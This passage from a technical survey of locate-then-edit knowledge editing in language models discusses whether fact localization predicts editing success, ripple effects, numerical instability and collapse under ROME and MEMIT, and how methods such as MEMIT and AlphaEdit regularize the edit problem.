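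Some edits also disturb the sampled inputs less than others. ROME's minimum disturbance is $\|r\|^2/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$, so for residuals of equal length, the disturbance is smaller when the key has a larger $k^\top C^{-1}k$. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) uses this quantity for MEMIT, and a counterpart for AlphaEdit, to describe how strongly a request interacts with an editor's constraints. Across 500 requests, the measure was 48.9 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 5th on zsRE, and about four to five times as large on CounterFact. Side effects can therefore differ greatly between individual facts in ways that an average doesn't show.

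### Does it matter where the network stores the fact?

The choice of layer adds more freedom. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle feed-forward layers could store any given fact equally well. If each fact instead belonged in one particular layer, finding that layer would remove much of the ambiguity.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. To estimate how much each layer carried a fact, they ran causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, here restoring five adjacent feed-forward outputs at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in separate trials, and scored each edit by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest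 possible rise. They used linear regressions to measure how much of the variation in scores the choice of layer and the tracing result explained.

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the edit prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| On paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| On neighboring subjects | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the facts that seemed to depend most on that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13).

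ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation behind the 94.7% in the first row probably reflects the last layer being a bad place to edit, and tracing had little left to predict. But that near-uniform success is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has only one place where an edit can work. On paraphrases, where the layer explains far less, tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points. Neither the layer nor the tracing result predicted damage to neighboring subjects.

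Hase and colleagues then looked for the connection in other tasks. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject, and forcing the right answer despite the noise. Across all five tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points on the edit prompt. For erasure, where knowing the location should help most, it added at most 0.3. Limiting the analysis to the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects made no real difference.

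Their proposed explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They point out that this would be surprising, since swapping the layers of a transformer damages it badly. The experiments cover only short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

Even when edits in different layers succeed equally, their side effects can differ. To measure damage to the model's general idea of a subject, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model complete "[subject] is a" and checked how much less probable those texts became after the edit. By this measure, it was generally better to edit later layers, mostly the opposite of the pattern for their other scores. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks* that edits to image models tended to make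 them worse at recognizing corrupted images, and that how much worse depended on the editing method and the layer. Methods that changed only a small fraction of the weights could retain more of the original robustness.

### Better ways of locating facts

Causal tracing might be a poor way to find where a network stores a fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that it doesn't help editing. They argue that it tends to find the components that turn a recalled fact into an answer, so they looked instead for the earlier layers that add the fact to the subject's vector. For athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier suddenly became good at predicting the person's sport from the model's internal state.

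"Mechanistic Unlearning" fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, keeping the number of trainable weights the same across most choices of location. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful degree to multiple-choice questions about these athletes, beating edits at other locations by more than 40%. The edited models were then retrained on the original sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. For the athletes left out of retraining, up to 63% of the old answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, when the task was to change every athlete in one sport, most locations did about equally well.

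Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided the search by choosing in advance which weights would learn the knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on questions about invented authors, and taught the models the forget set by updating only a random 10% of the feed-forward value vectors. They then tried to remove it by changing either only those vectors or only a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, changing the original vectors did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting and retention (every p-value was above 0.3). Changing the other vectors could also reproduce the feed-forward outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set about as well as changing the original ones could. This is strong evidence for non-uniqueness because the match holds inside the network as well as in its answers.

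In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and reached a more favorable view of localization. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to its own random 5% of a pool containing most of the network's weights. They then scored unlearning methods on whether they changed the weights that held the details, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When removing email addresses from the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915. SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the informed method, but after further fine-tuning on other people's details, the model treated with the informed method leaked the fewest of them.

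These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured what the model produced right after unlearning, and many different weight changes can achieve that. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the removal survived more training, after which solutions with similar outputs can behave differently. Still, their informed method differed from SimNPO in both training objective and location, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the region. For driver's licenses and phone numbers, SimNPO held up as well as the informed method. Both experiments confined the knowledge artificially, so neither establishes how localized facts are after ordinary training.

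The reverse inference, from a successful edit at some location to the network storing the behavior there, is even weaker. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested edits meant to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by intervening on 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of its attention blocks). A standard intervention worked much better on heads chosen for how well they distinguished true from false answers than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random sets of 16 were often just as good as the chosen set, and both nearly matched an edit to all the heads. Of 24 heads sampled individually, five were each enough alone.

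### Which other answers should change?

So far we have assumed that the wanted outputs are fixed and only the weights are free. Real requests also leave many outputs unspecified. If a model learns that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, it should presumably name her when asked who Coppola's wife was, and give Coppola's birthplace when asked where Stern's husband was born. The engineer didn't put these questions in the edit set, but they don't belong in the keep set either.

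Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. The traditional scores for success, generality and locality don't cover them. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the benchmarks RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, and MQuAKE do cover them, by testing whether an edit carries over to related facts or multi-step questions.

The one-layer formulas have no mechanism for working out such consequences. How much of $r$ carries over to the question about Coppola's wife depends on the similarity between two keys, one read at "Stern" and the other at "Coppola". Nothing in the algebra makes that similarity depend on who is married to whom. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", takes two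 edits.

Prompts about Grete Stern's marriage and her birthplace, however, share one key, so every solution shifts the layer's output by the full $r$ on both, whatever $N$ one adds. Protecting her birthplace therefore depends only on the choice of $v$, not on the 67 million free dimensions. This is why ROME's search for $v$ includes a penalty for changing how the model completes "Grete Stern is a".

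It isn't always clear what such a penalty should protect. In one test edit, Meng and colleagues taught GPT-2 XL that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. After ROME's edit, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, which fits the new profession. After fine-tuning with a cap on the weight change, it still correctly credited him with discovering radium. Meng and colleagues treat the radium answer as a failure to generalize, but they also warn that edited models will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence, as the vaccine claim clearly does not. A person told only that Curie worked in medicine wouldn't know which of his discoveries to give up.

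*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives an example with the same structure, in which Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Regularization can single out one $\Delta$, and that $\Delta$ will produce some answer about Curie's discoveries, but the answer comes from a preference about weights or keys, not from any judgment about Curie. Inverse-problem theory is of limited use here because it takes the data $y$ as given, and in these cases part of $y$ is unspecified.

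When a correction is true, an engineer can look up its consequences, such as where Coppola was born, and add them to the edit set. Each addition is another equation with side effects of its own, and there is no natural point at which to stop. False edits, like those in CounterFact, have no consequences to look up, so someone has to decide what would follow if Curie had been a physician. A model's score then partly measures whether its answers match that person's.

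## Instability: why a small edit can do large damage

A preference such as "change the weights as little as possible" selects one solution, but that solution can still be very sensitive to the numbers in the request. Those numbers are never exact, because the value $v$ comes from a search that has to stop at some point and the key $k$ changes with the wording of the prompt.

### Two keys that nearly coincide

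Take a layer with one output and two weights. Two edits have the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, and the engineer wants the first output to stay the same and the second to rise by 1. A weight change $(a, b)$ must then satisfy

$$a = 0,\qquad a + 0.01\,b = 1,$$

so it must be $(0, 100)$. The keys differ only by 0.01 in their second entry, and the layer has to multiply this difference by 100 to separate the outputs. If the second target is 1.01 instead of 1, the weight change becomes $(0, 101)$. An error of 0.01 in the target has moved the answer by 1.

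The singular values explain the factor of 100. The matrix with the two keys as its rows has singular values of about 1.41 and 0.0071. The large one corresponds to raising both outputs together, and the small one to raising one output while lowering the other. The error of 0.01 splits into about 0.0071 along each of these directions. Solving for the edit divides each part by its singular value, which reduces the first part to about 0.005 but increases the second to about 1.

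In this case the relative error doesn't grow, because an error of 1 in an answer of 100 is still 1%. It does grow if the engineer wants both outputs to rise by 1. The exact answer is then $(1, 0)$, and the same error of 0.01 changes it to $(1, 1)$, so the error is as large as the answer. The relative error has grown about 141 times, close to the limit of 200 set by the condition number.

A test on the edited prompts would miss the damage, since both outputs are still within 0.01 of their targets. But the output for the input $(0, 1)$, which should not have changed, shifts by 1. In the first version of the example, where the weight change is $(0, 100)$, it shifts by 100 even without any error. Regularized methods avoid such large weight changes by accepting slightly missed targets.

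The same algebra holds for any batch of edits to one layer. Suppose the columns of $K$ are linearly independent keys, and we choose the smallest weight change that meets every target. Then an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the residuals can cause an error of size $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}(K)$ in the weights, where $\sigma_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest singular value of $K$. For a single edit, $\sigma_{\min}(K)$ is the length of the key.

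### Near-parallel keys in real models

Keys this close together occur most obviously for two facts about the same subject, but different subjects can also have similar keys. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that the key for Michael Jordan is very similar to that of text related to Kobe, another basketball player.

The inverse covariance $C^{-1}$ in ROME's and MEMIT's formulas may also cause amplification, since it stretches directions that are rare among the sampled keys. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues found that rephrasing prompts shifted the layer's output by an average of 26, although the keys barely changed (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.92). They therefore attribute the shift to $C^{-1}$. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced the shift to 17.4, which merged values could tolerate.

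The amplification in this test was real, but only by a factor of 1.5. One reason is that $C^{-1}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of ROME's formula, so it amplifies the change in the key only to the extent that the change lies in rarer directions than $k$ does. MEMIT's formula behaves similarly. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) suggests that over-amplified weak directions may also contribute to poor results early in a long run of edits.

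Liu and colleagues argue that editors can drop $C$ because keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in their data. But an average that low still allows for exceptions like Jordan and Kobe, where $C$ may be useful.

### When a single edit could ruin a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit could make a language model collapse. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, they edited three models one fact at a time, restoring the original weights between edits. After each edit they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of ordinary text. Lower perplexity is better, and they counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse.

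Of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact, editing a single one with ROME made GPT-2 XL collapse in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7b in 21, fewer than one edit in 250 for each model. But the worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391. It also cut the model's accuracy from 75% to 52% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and from 61% to zero on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

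Locality scores were poor predictors of damage to the model. One GPT-2 XL edit, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, had a perfect locality score but raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275. Another, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity at 68.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same one. ROME is supposed to use an average key $\bar k$, taken over several copies of the prompt with different random text in front. The code used $\bar k$ in some places and the key $k^\circ$ of the plain prompt in others:

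$$\Delta_{\text{code}}=\frac{(v-W_0k^\circ)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1}k^\circ}.$$

If ROME uses the same key $k$ throughout, the denominator $k^\top C^{-1}k$ is always positive, and when it is small, the vector $C^{-1}k$ in the numerator is small too. In this case, Kantorovich's inequality limits ROME's weight change to at most $(\kappa+1)/(2\sqrt{\kappa})$ times the size of the smallest change that fits the edit, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $C$. With two different keys there is no such limit, because the denominator can get arbitrarily close to zero while the numerator stays large.

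In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 12.78 for normal ones. In GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.04 and 9.60. The numerators differed by about a factor of two between the two kinds of edit.

The faulty formula also passes the basic test of an edit. Since $\Delta_{\text{code}}k^\circ = v-W_0k^\circ$ exactly, the edited layer returns $v$ on the plain prompt. $\Delta_{\text{code}}$ is one of many exact solutions to the edit equation, though it is sometimes enormous. That exactness helps explain why the fault was hard to notice. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the original code had a success score of 99.9%.

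In most of the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the NATO". The plain key then belongs to the first token, which has no earlier text to draw on and whose internal vector is very different from those of later tokens. Random text in front moves the word out of first position, so $\bar k$ and $k^\circ$ differ greatly. Llama-2 avoids this because its tokenizer inserts a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, Llama-2 also collapsed on such subjects. Its 21 failures with the marker in place involved subjects ending in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

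The repair was to use the average key $\bar k$ everywhere. On the facts that had made GPT-J collapse, this reduced the highest perplexity from 25,909 to 52, compared with 49 for the unedited model. But most of these edits failed, with success rates of 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2, because the repaired formula fits $\bar k$ while the plain prompt still produces $k^\circ$. Putting random text in front of the test prompts raised success to between 91% and 100%, but a model's owner can't realistically expect users to do that.

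Gupta and colleagues also tried using the plain key everywhere in the formula. This worked about as well on separate edits to GPT-J, which suggests that using the same key throughout matters more than which key it is. The sudden collapses therefore came from the code, not from the constrained problem that Meng and colleagues derived. After the repair, making many edits still damaged the model gradually.

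### Weak directions in a model's hidden vectors

Ren and colleagues propose a more general reason why edits do damage, one that would apply even when the code is correct. They base it on the spectra behind the condition numbers in the millions that they found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each layer, the columns of their matrix $H$ are the 4,096-entry output vectors of the second feed-forward matrix on 100,000 passages of web text, minus their average. The last column of the table below gives the effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry appreciable signal, as a share of all 4,096.

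| Layer | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 | 0.0000034 | 57 million | 79% |
| 10 | 303 | 0.0000076 | 40 million | 76% |
| 15 | 505 | 0.00012 | 4.2 million | 78% |
| 20 | 538 | 0.0000072 | 75 million | 80% |
| 25 | 619 | 0.0000095 | 65 million | 80% |
| 30 | 4,922 | 0.000039 | 128 million | 50% |
| 31 | 13,003 | 0.0031 | 4.3 million | 25% |

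Up to layer 25, the effective rank is high, so the huge condition numbers there come from the smallest singular values. Most directions are much stronger.

Ren and colleagues then ask how large an edit's effect is compared with the signal that normally travels in each direction. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th singular direction of $H$ and $\sigma_i$ its singular value. The squared components of the $n$ recorded vectors along $u_i$ add up to $\sigma_i^2$, so their typical (root-mean-square) size is $\sigma_i/\sqrt n$. If an edit changes a hidden vector by $\Delta h$, the component of that change along $u_i$ is $c_i = u_i^\top\Delta h$. Dividing its size by the typical signal gives the relative change rate:

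$$R_i=\frac{|c_i|}{\sigma_i/\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_i|}{\sigma_i}.$$

At layer 30, the typical signal is about 15.6 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. A change of 0.001 is negligible in the strongest direction ($R\approx 0.00006$) but more than 8,000 times the typical signal in the weakest.

Ren and colleagues prove that if an edit's component along the weakest direction has size $\varepsilon$, then $R$ in that direction is $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}$. This only restates the definition of $R$ for one direction. The result doesn't show that edits put much of their change into weak directions, or that anything depends on those directions. They acknowledge both limits and describe a large $R$ as a structural risk that doesn't directly imply failure.

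The very weakest directions probably do not matter. Models like Llama usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding alone would change a hidden vector by far more than 0.00000012, so later layers can hardly use a signal that small, even in an unedited model.

### What the measurements showed

After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest values of $R$ at layer 30 were in the directions with the smallest singular values, as the theory predicts. This is a weak test because $\sigma_i$ is in the denominator of $R$, so we would see this result unless the edits' effects shrank at least as fast as the signal did.

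A single edit by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit gave $R>1$ in at least 4,093 of the 4,096 directions at each measured layer from 5 to 30, and the largest values often exceeded a million. At layer 15, after one AlphaEdit edit, the mean of $R$ was 20.9, but nearly all of that came from one direction, where $R$ was 81,100. Without that direction, the mean would have been about 1.1.

Even a value of 1.1 in a typical direction would mean that one edit changes hidden vectors by about as much as they normally vary, which is hard to believe of a model that still works. The average size of the change was also the same for all three methods, 1.79 at layer 10 and 9.00 at layer 30, even though they compute different weight changes. It then fell to at most 0.53 at layer 31. Because of this match and the sudden drop, I suspect that part of the change may come from how it was measured.

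To test whether $R$ predicts actual damage, Ren and colleagues took the median of $R$ over the directions in each edited layer, averaged these medians across layers, and tracked the average over a series of edits. The table gives the rank correlation between this average and four scores, where −1 means that the score always fell as the average rose. Portability measures whether the model also gets the consequences of an edit right, such as the reversed relation. WISE is a method that stores edits in additional parameters.

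| Score | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| Generality | −0.86 | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.66 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and mostly strong for MEMIT. For WISE, only the correlation with success is statistically significant, and for AlphaEdit, none are. Judging by the p-values, there were only about nine checkpoints per method.

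A bigger problem is that $R$ and the damage both grow as edits accumulate, so any other quantity that grows with the number of edits, including the number itself, would correlate similarly with the damage. To support the proposed mechanism, $R$ would have to predict damage better than those simpler quantities do.

Comparing methods also gives evidence against $R$ as a predictor of collapse under repeated editing. MEND, which trains a helper network to compute weight changes, gave $R>1$ in at most 14 directions per edited layer of Llama-3.1 after one edit, but it collapsed so quickly under repeated editing that Ren and colleagues had to leave it out of the correlations. AlphaEdit gave $R>1$ in almost every direction and held up much better.

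### Damage to the strong directions

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to the opposite end of the spectrum. They computed the singular values of the feed-forward weight matrices themselves in Llama 3 8B and ran three experiments.

First, they rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest singular directions and tested the model on language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping just enough directions to cover 5% of the sum of the singular values preserved about 63% of the original performance. Several of these tasks have only two answers, so guessing would earn part of that score.

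They then added random noise of a fixed total size to different parts of the spectrum. Noise in the strongest directions, those covering the first 20% of the sum, sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest 30% had little or no effect. This is direct evidence about behavior, which Ren and colleagues' theorem does not provide. However, the comparison somewhat favors this result because each part covered an equal share of the sum. The strongest parts therefore contained fewer directions, and each direction received more of the noise.

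The third experiment applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. The model's performance was stable at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10, and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to where they had started. However, similarity to the original strong part of the matrix fell sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already deteriorating. This makes it less clear that the loss of this structure caused the first damage.

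The proposed fix removes the part of each weight change that involves a strong input or output direction. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT's success score was 96% with this filter and 62% without it. An intervention like this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. But in GPT-J, the filter also kept the norm of an edited matrix at 163, compared with 20,947 without it and 106 before any editing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making smaller changes, regardless of their direction.

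### Do the two accounts conflict?

As mathematics they don't, because they decompose different matrices. Ren and colleagues analyze the layer's outputs $H$, and Zhang and colleagues analyze the weights $W_0$. If the columns of $K$ are the incoming keys with their average subtracted, then $H=W_0K$ and

$$HH^\top=W_0\,KK^\top W_0^\top .$$

A direction can be weak in $H$ because $W_0$ shrinks it, or because the keys that would produce it rarely occur. If the keys were spread equally in all directions, the strong output directions of $W_0$ and $H$ would necessarily be the same, but the spectra of real models give no reason to expect such an even spread.

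The two studies also measure different things. $R$ measures the size of a change relative to the signal already present, while the noise experiment fixes the size of the change and measures its effect on the model's behavior. All of an edit's harm could therefore come from its change in a strong direction, even if its largest relative change is in a weak one.

They do conflict as explanations of why edited models fail. If distorted weak directions were the main cause, pushing edits out of the strong directions and into the weaker ones should make matters worse, at least where the two sets of directions overlap, but the filter made them better. The test is imperfect because the filter's "weak" directions are all those outside the strongest 10% of the sum, not just the extreme tail that produces the largest values of $R$.

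Some of Ren and colleagues' own measurements also favor the strong directions. They checked how well the leading singular directions of $H$ at layer 30 still matched the originals after editing, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, these scores can be set beside its accuracy on reasoning problems:

| | 10 ROME edits | 100 ROME edits | 100 AlphaEdit edits |
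|---|---|---|---|
| Match of the 10 strongest directions | 0.936 | 0.000 | 0.994 |
| Match of the 2,000 strongest directions | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.105 |
| Reasoning accuracy | 2.7 points lower | Near zero | Close to the original |

The model kept working when only the ten strongest directions were preserved, and failed when they were lost. The match over 2,000 directions, including many weaker ones, was poor in all three cases and didn't distinguish the working models from the broken one.

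These scores are themselves erratic. In Llama-3.1, the match over 2,000 directions was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four, a pattern that accumulating damage can't explain. The scores for the ten strongest directions are steadier, but in Llama-2-13B they fell to 0.004 after nine ROME edits and were back at 0.992 after ten. Neither study reports a more direct test, which would add changes of equal size to the strong and weak directions of $H$ in the same model and compare the effects on its answers.

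## How existing editing methods regularize the problem

Editing methods avoid enormous weight changes mainly by fitting their targets less closely or by restricting the directions in which the weights can change. Several of the best-known methods solve the same problem with different settings.

### One objective and its limits

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of a batch of edits, $V$ the wanted values and $R=V-W_0K$ the residuals. With $V_0=W_0K_0$ for the layer's present outputs on the sampled keys, the objective is

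$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K-V\|_F^2+\lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|_F^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the edits miss their targets. The second is the disturbance to the sampled keys, which equals $\lambda_2\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda_1(\Delta K-R)K^\top+\lambda_2\Delta C=0$, and therefore

$$\Delta=\lambda_1RK^\top(\lambda_1KK^\top+\lambda_2C)^{-1}.$$

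Only the ratio $\lambda=\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ affects the answer. MEMIT uses this formula, by default with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=15{,}000$.

In inverse-problem theory this is Tikhonov regularization, which statisticians call ridge regression. Its standard form minimizes a misfit plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of the unknown. To see the match, define $\Delta'=\Delta C^{1/2}$ and $K'=C^{-1/2}K$. Dividing the objective by $\lambda_1$ then turns it into

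$$\|\Delta'K'-R\|_F^2+\lambda\|\Delta'\|_F^2 .$$

This is an identity, provided that $C$ is invertible. MEMIT is ridge regression in which $C$ determines what counts as a large change.

*Moir* (2026) describes $C$ as a choice of metric on the layer's inputs. It also shows that an exact-fit solution doesn't depend on how one weights the layer's output directions, because the targets already fix the outputs. An editor can therefore protect the strong output directions only by choosing a different $v$ or missing its target.

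As $\lambda_1\to\infty$, the edits have to hold exactly, and the solution becomes

$$\Delta=R\,(K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1}.$$

ROME uses this formula for a single edit, and EMMET, which extends ROME to many facts, uses it for a batch. The formula requires the edited keys to be linearly independent.

The opposite limit, $\lambda_2\to\infty$, is supposed to give null-space editing, which allows only changes that leave the sampled keys' outputs alone. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues derive this limit for linearly independent sampled keys, so there can be no more keys than a key has entries. If $C$ is invertible, the limit is $\Delta=0$, because every direction is penalized and an infinite penalty forbids any edit. Real samples have far more keys than a key has entries. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues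 (2026) collected about 40 million keys from Llama 3 8B, where a key has 14,336 entries. Null-space editing therefore requires choosing which directions to treat as free, although strictly speaking none of them are.

### Filter factors

Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of $K'$. Each belongs to a pattern across the batch, such as "raise both outputs together" or "raise one and lower the other". Ridge regression multiplies each pattern's part of the exact solution by a filter factor

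$$\varphi_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}.$$

Where $\sigma_i^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the factor is close to 1 and that part of the requested change stays almost the same. Where $\sigma_i^2$ is much smaller, the factor is close to 0 and little of that part remains. Truncation, another classical method, uses factors of exactly 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it.

In the earlier example, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$ have wanted output changes of 0 and 1. The squared singular values of the key matrix are about 2 and 0.00005. If we penalize the plain size of the weight change with $\lambda=0.001$, the filter factors are 0.9995 for moving both outputs together and 0.048 for separating them.

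| Method | Weight change | Two outputs | Shift of the input (0, 1) | Effect on the weights of a 0.01 error in the second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | (0, 100) | 0 and 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | (0.48, 4.8) | 0.48 and 0.52 | 4.8 | 0.048 |
| Truncation to one singular value | (0.50, 0.0025) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

Ridge regression makes the weights about 20 times smaller and reduces their sensitivity to the error by the same factor. It gains this stability by making the layer respond almost identically to the two prompts. The prompt that should have stayed the same gets nearly half of the edit, and the prompt that was meant to change gets barely more than half.

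How far ridge regression misses the targets depends on the request. If the engineer wants both outputs to rise by 1, the ridge solution with the same penalty is about $(0.9995, 0.0048)$, and both outputs come within 0.001 of their targets. An error of 0.01 in the second target changes the weights by about 5% of their size, compared with 100% for the exact fit. Ridge regression assumes that the right solution has little component along the weak directions, which is true here.

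For a single MEMIT edit there is only one singular value, and its square is $s=k^\top C^{-1}k$. The layer's output moves by

$$\Delta k=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,r ,$$

so every single edit falls short of its target by a fraction $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$. It can still succeed, because the answer only has to become the most probable one, and the search for $v$ usually aims for more than that.

A fixed $\lambda$ treats facts unequally. Suppose $s$ is 49 times as large at the 95th percentile of requests as at the 5th, the spread that *MetaKE* reported for zsRE. If $\lambda$ lets the edit at the 95th percentile receive 90% of its residual, the edit at the 5th receives only about 16%. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern across 10,000 CounterFact edits made with their own editor, GEdit, at a fixed strength of 15,000. Edits with a low ratio, comparable to $s/\lambda$, tended to fail but did little damage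 to other answers, while those with a high ratio mostly succeeded but did more damage. The fixed strength was too high for Llama 3 and too low for GPT-J.

### Null-space editing and why it leaks

*AlphaEdit* (2024) projects the weight change onto the null space of $K_0$, so that $\Delta K_0=0$, and then drops the second term of the objective as unnecessary. Since $C$ usually has no exact null space, the method takes the eigenvectors of $C$ with eigenvalues below a threshold, typically 0.02, and treats those eigenvalues as zero. With $P$ for the projection onto these directions, the update is

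$$\Delta=RK^\top P\,(KK^\top P+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad \lambda=10 .$$

AlphaEdit regularizes twice, with a hard cutoff on input directions and a ridge penalty on the size of the remaining change. It assumes that the right solution lies in directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

One can compare the editors by the penalty they put on a squared unit of weight change along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $c$:

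| Method | Common directions ($c\ge 0.02$) | Rare directions ($c<0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ridge | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| MEMIT | $15{,}000\,c$ | $15{,}000\,c$ |
| AlphaEdit | infinite | 10 |
| BetaEdit | infinite | $10+\lambda_1c$ |

BetaEdit is a corrected version of AlphaEdit. The $\lambda_1$ in BetaEdit's row is its own weight on the penalty for disturbing the sampled keys. AlphaEdit has no such penalty in the rare directions, even though the sampled keys have small components there.

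Those components cause the leak. If $q_j$ are the eigenvectors of $C$ and $c_j$ their eigenvalues, the squared disturbance to the sampled keys is

$$\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2=\sum_j c_j\|\Delta q_j\|^2 .$$

AlphaEdit only uses directions with $c_j<0.02$, so the disturbance is less than $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.14$ times the size of the weight change. This guarantee is much weaker than zero disturbance, and the bound grows with the weight change.

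*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) gives a bound of the same kind. It also reports that after 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, only about 0.0003% of the update fell outside the directions AlphaEdit allows. The projection therefore works very well, and the leak occurs because those directions are not exactly a null space.

The leak has two explanations, which apply to different inputs. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) attributes it to the threshold, which accounts for disturbances to the sampled keys. Sugawara and Okada point to the finite sample, which matters for keys outside it. With fewer sampled keys than a key has entries, $C$ has an exact null space, and AlphaEdit could protect the whole sample perfectly. But a key from any other text might have a large component in that space. Adding more text covers more of those keys but also shrinks the exact null space until nothing is left, so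 a larger sample can't remove the need for a threshold.

The BetaEdit experiments measured the leak directly as $\|\Delta K_0\|_F$ over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's leak was nonzero, grew throughout, and was often larger than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT does not require these outputs to stay unchanged. AlphaEdit's locality was already lower after 300 CounterFact edits, at 19.4%, compared with 21.5% for MEMIT and 22.3% for the unedited model. These scores are low because the original answer has to be the model's top prediction. AlphaEdit did better on generality, with 71.5% against 61.0%. On GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, the two methods' locality scores differed by at most 0.4 points.

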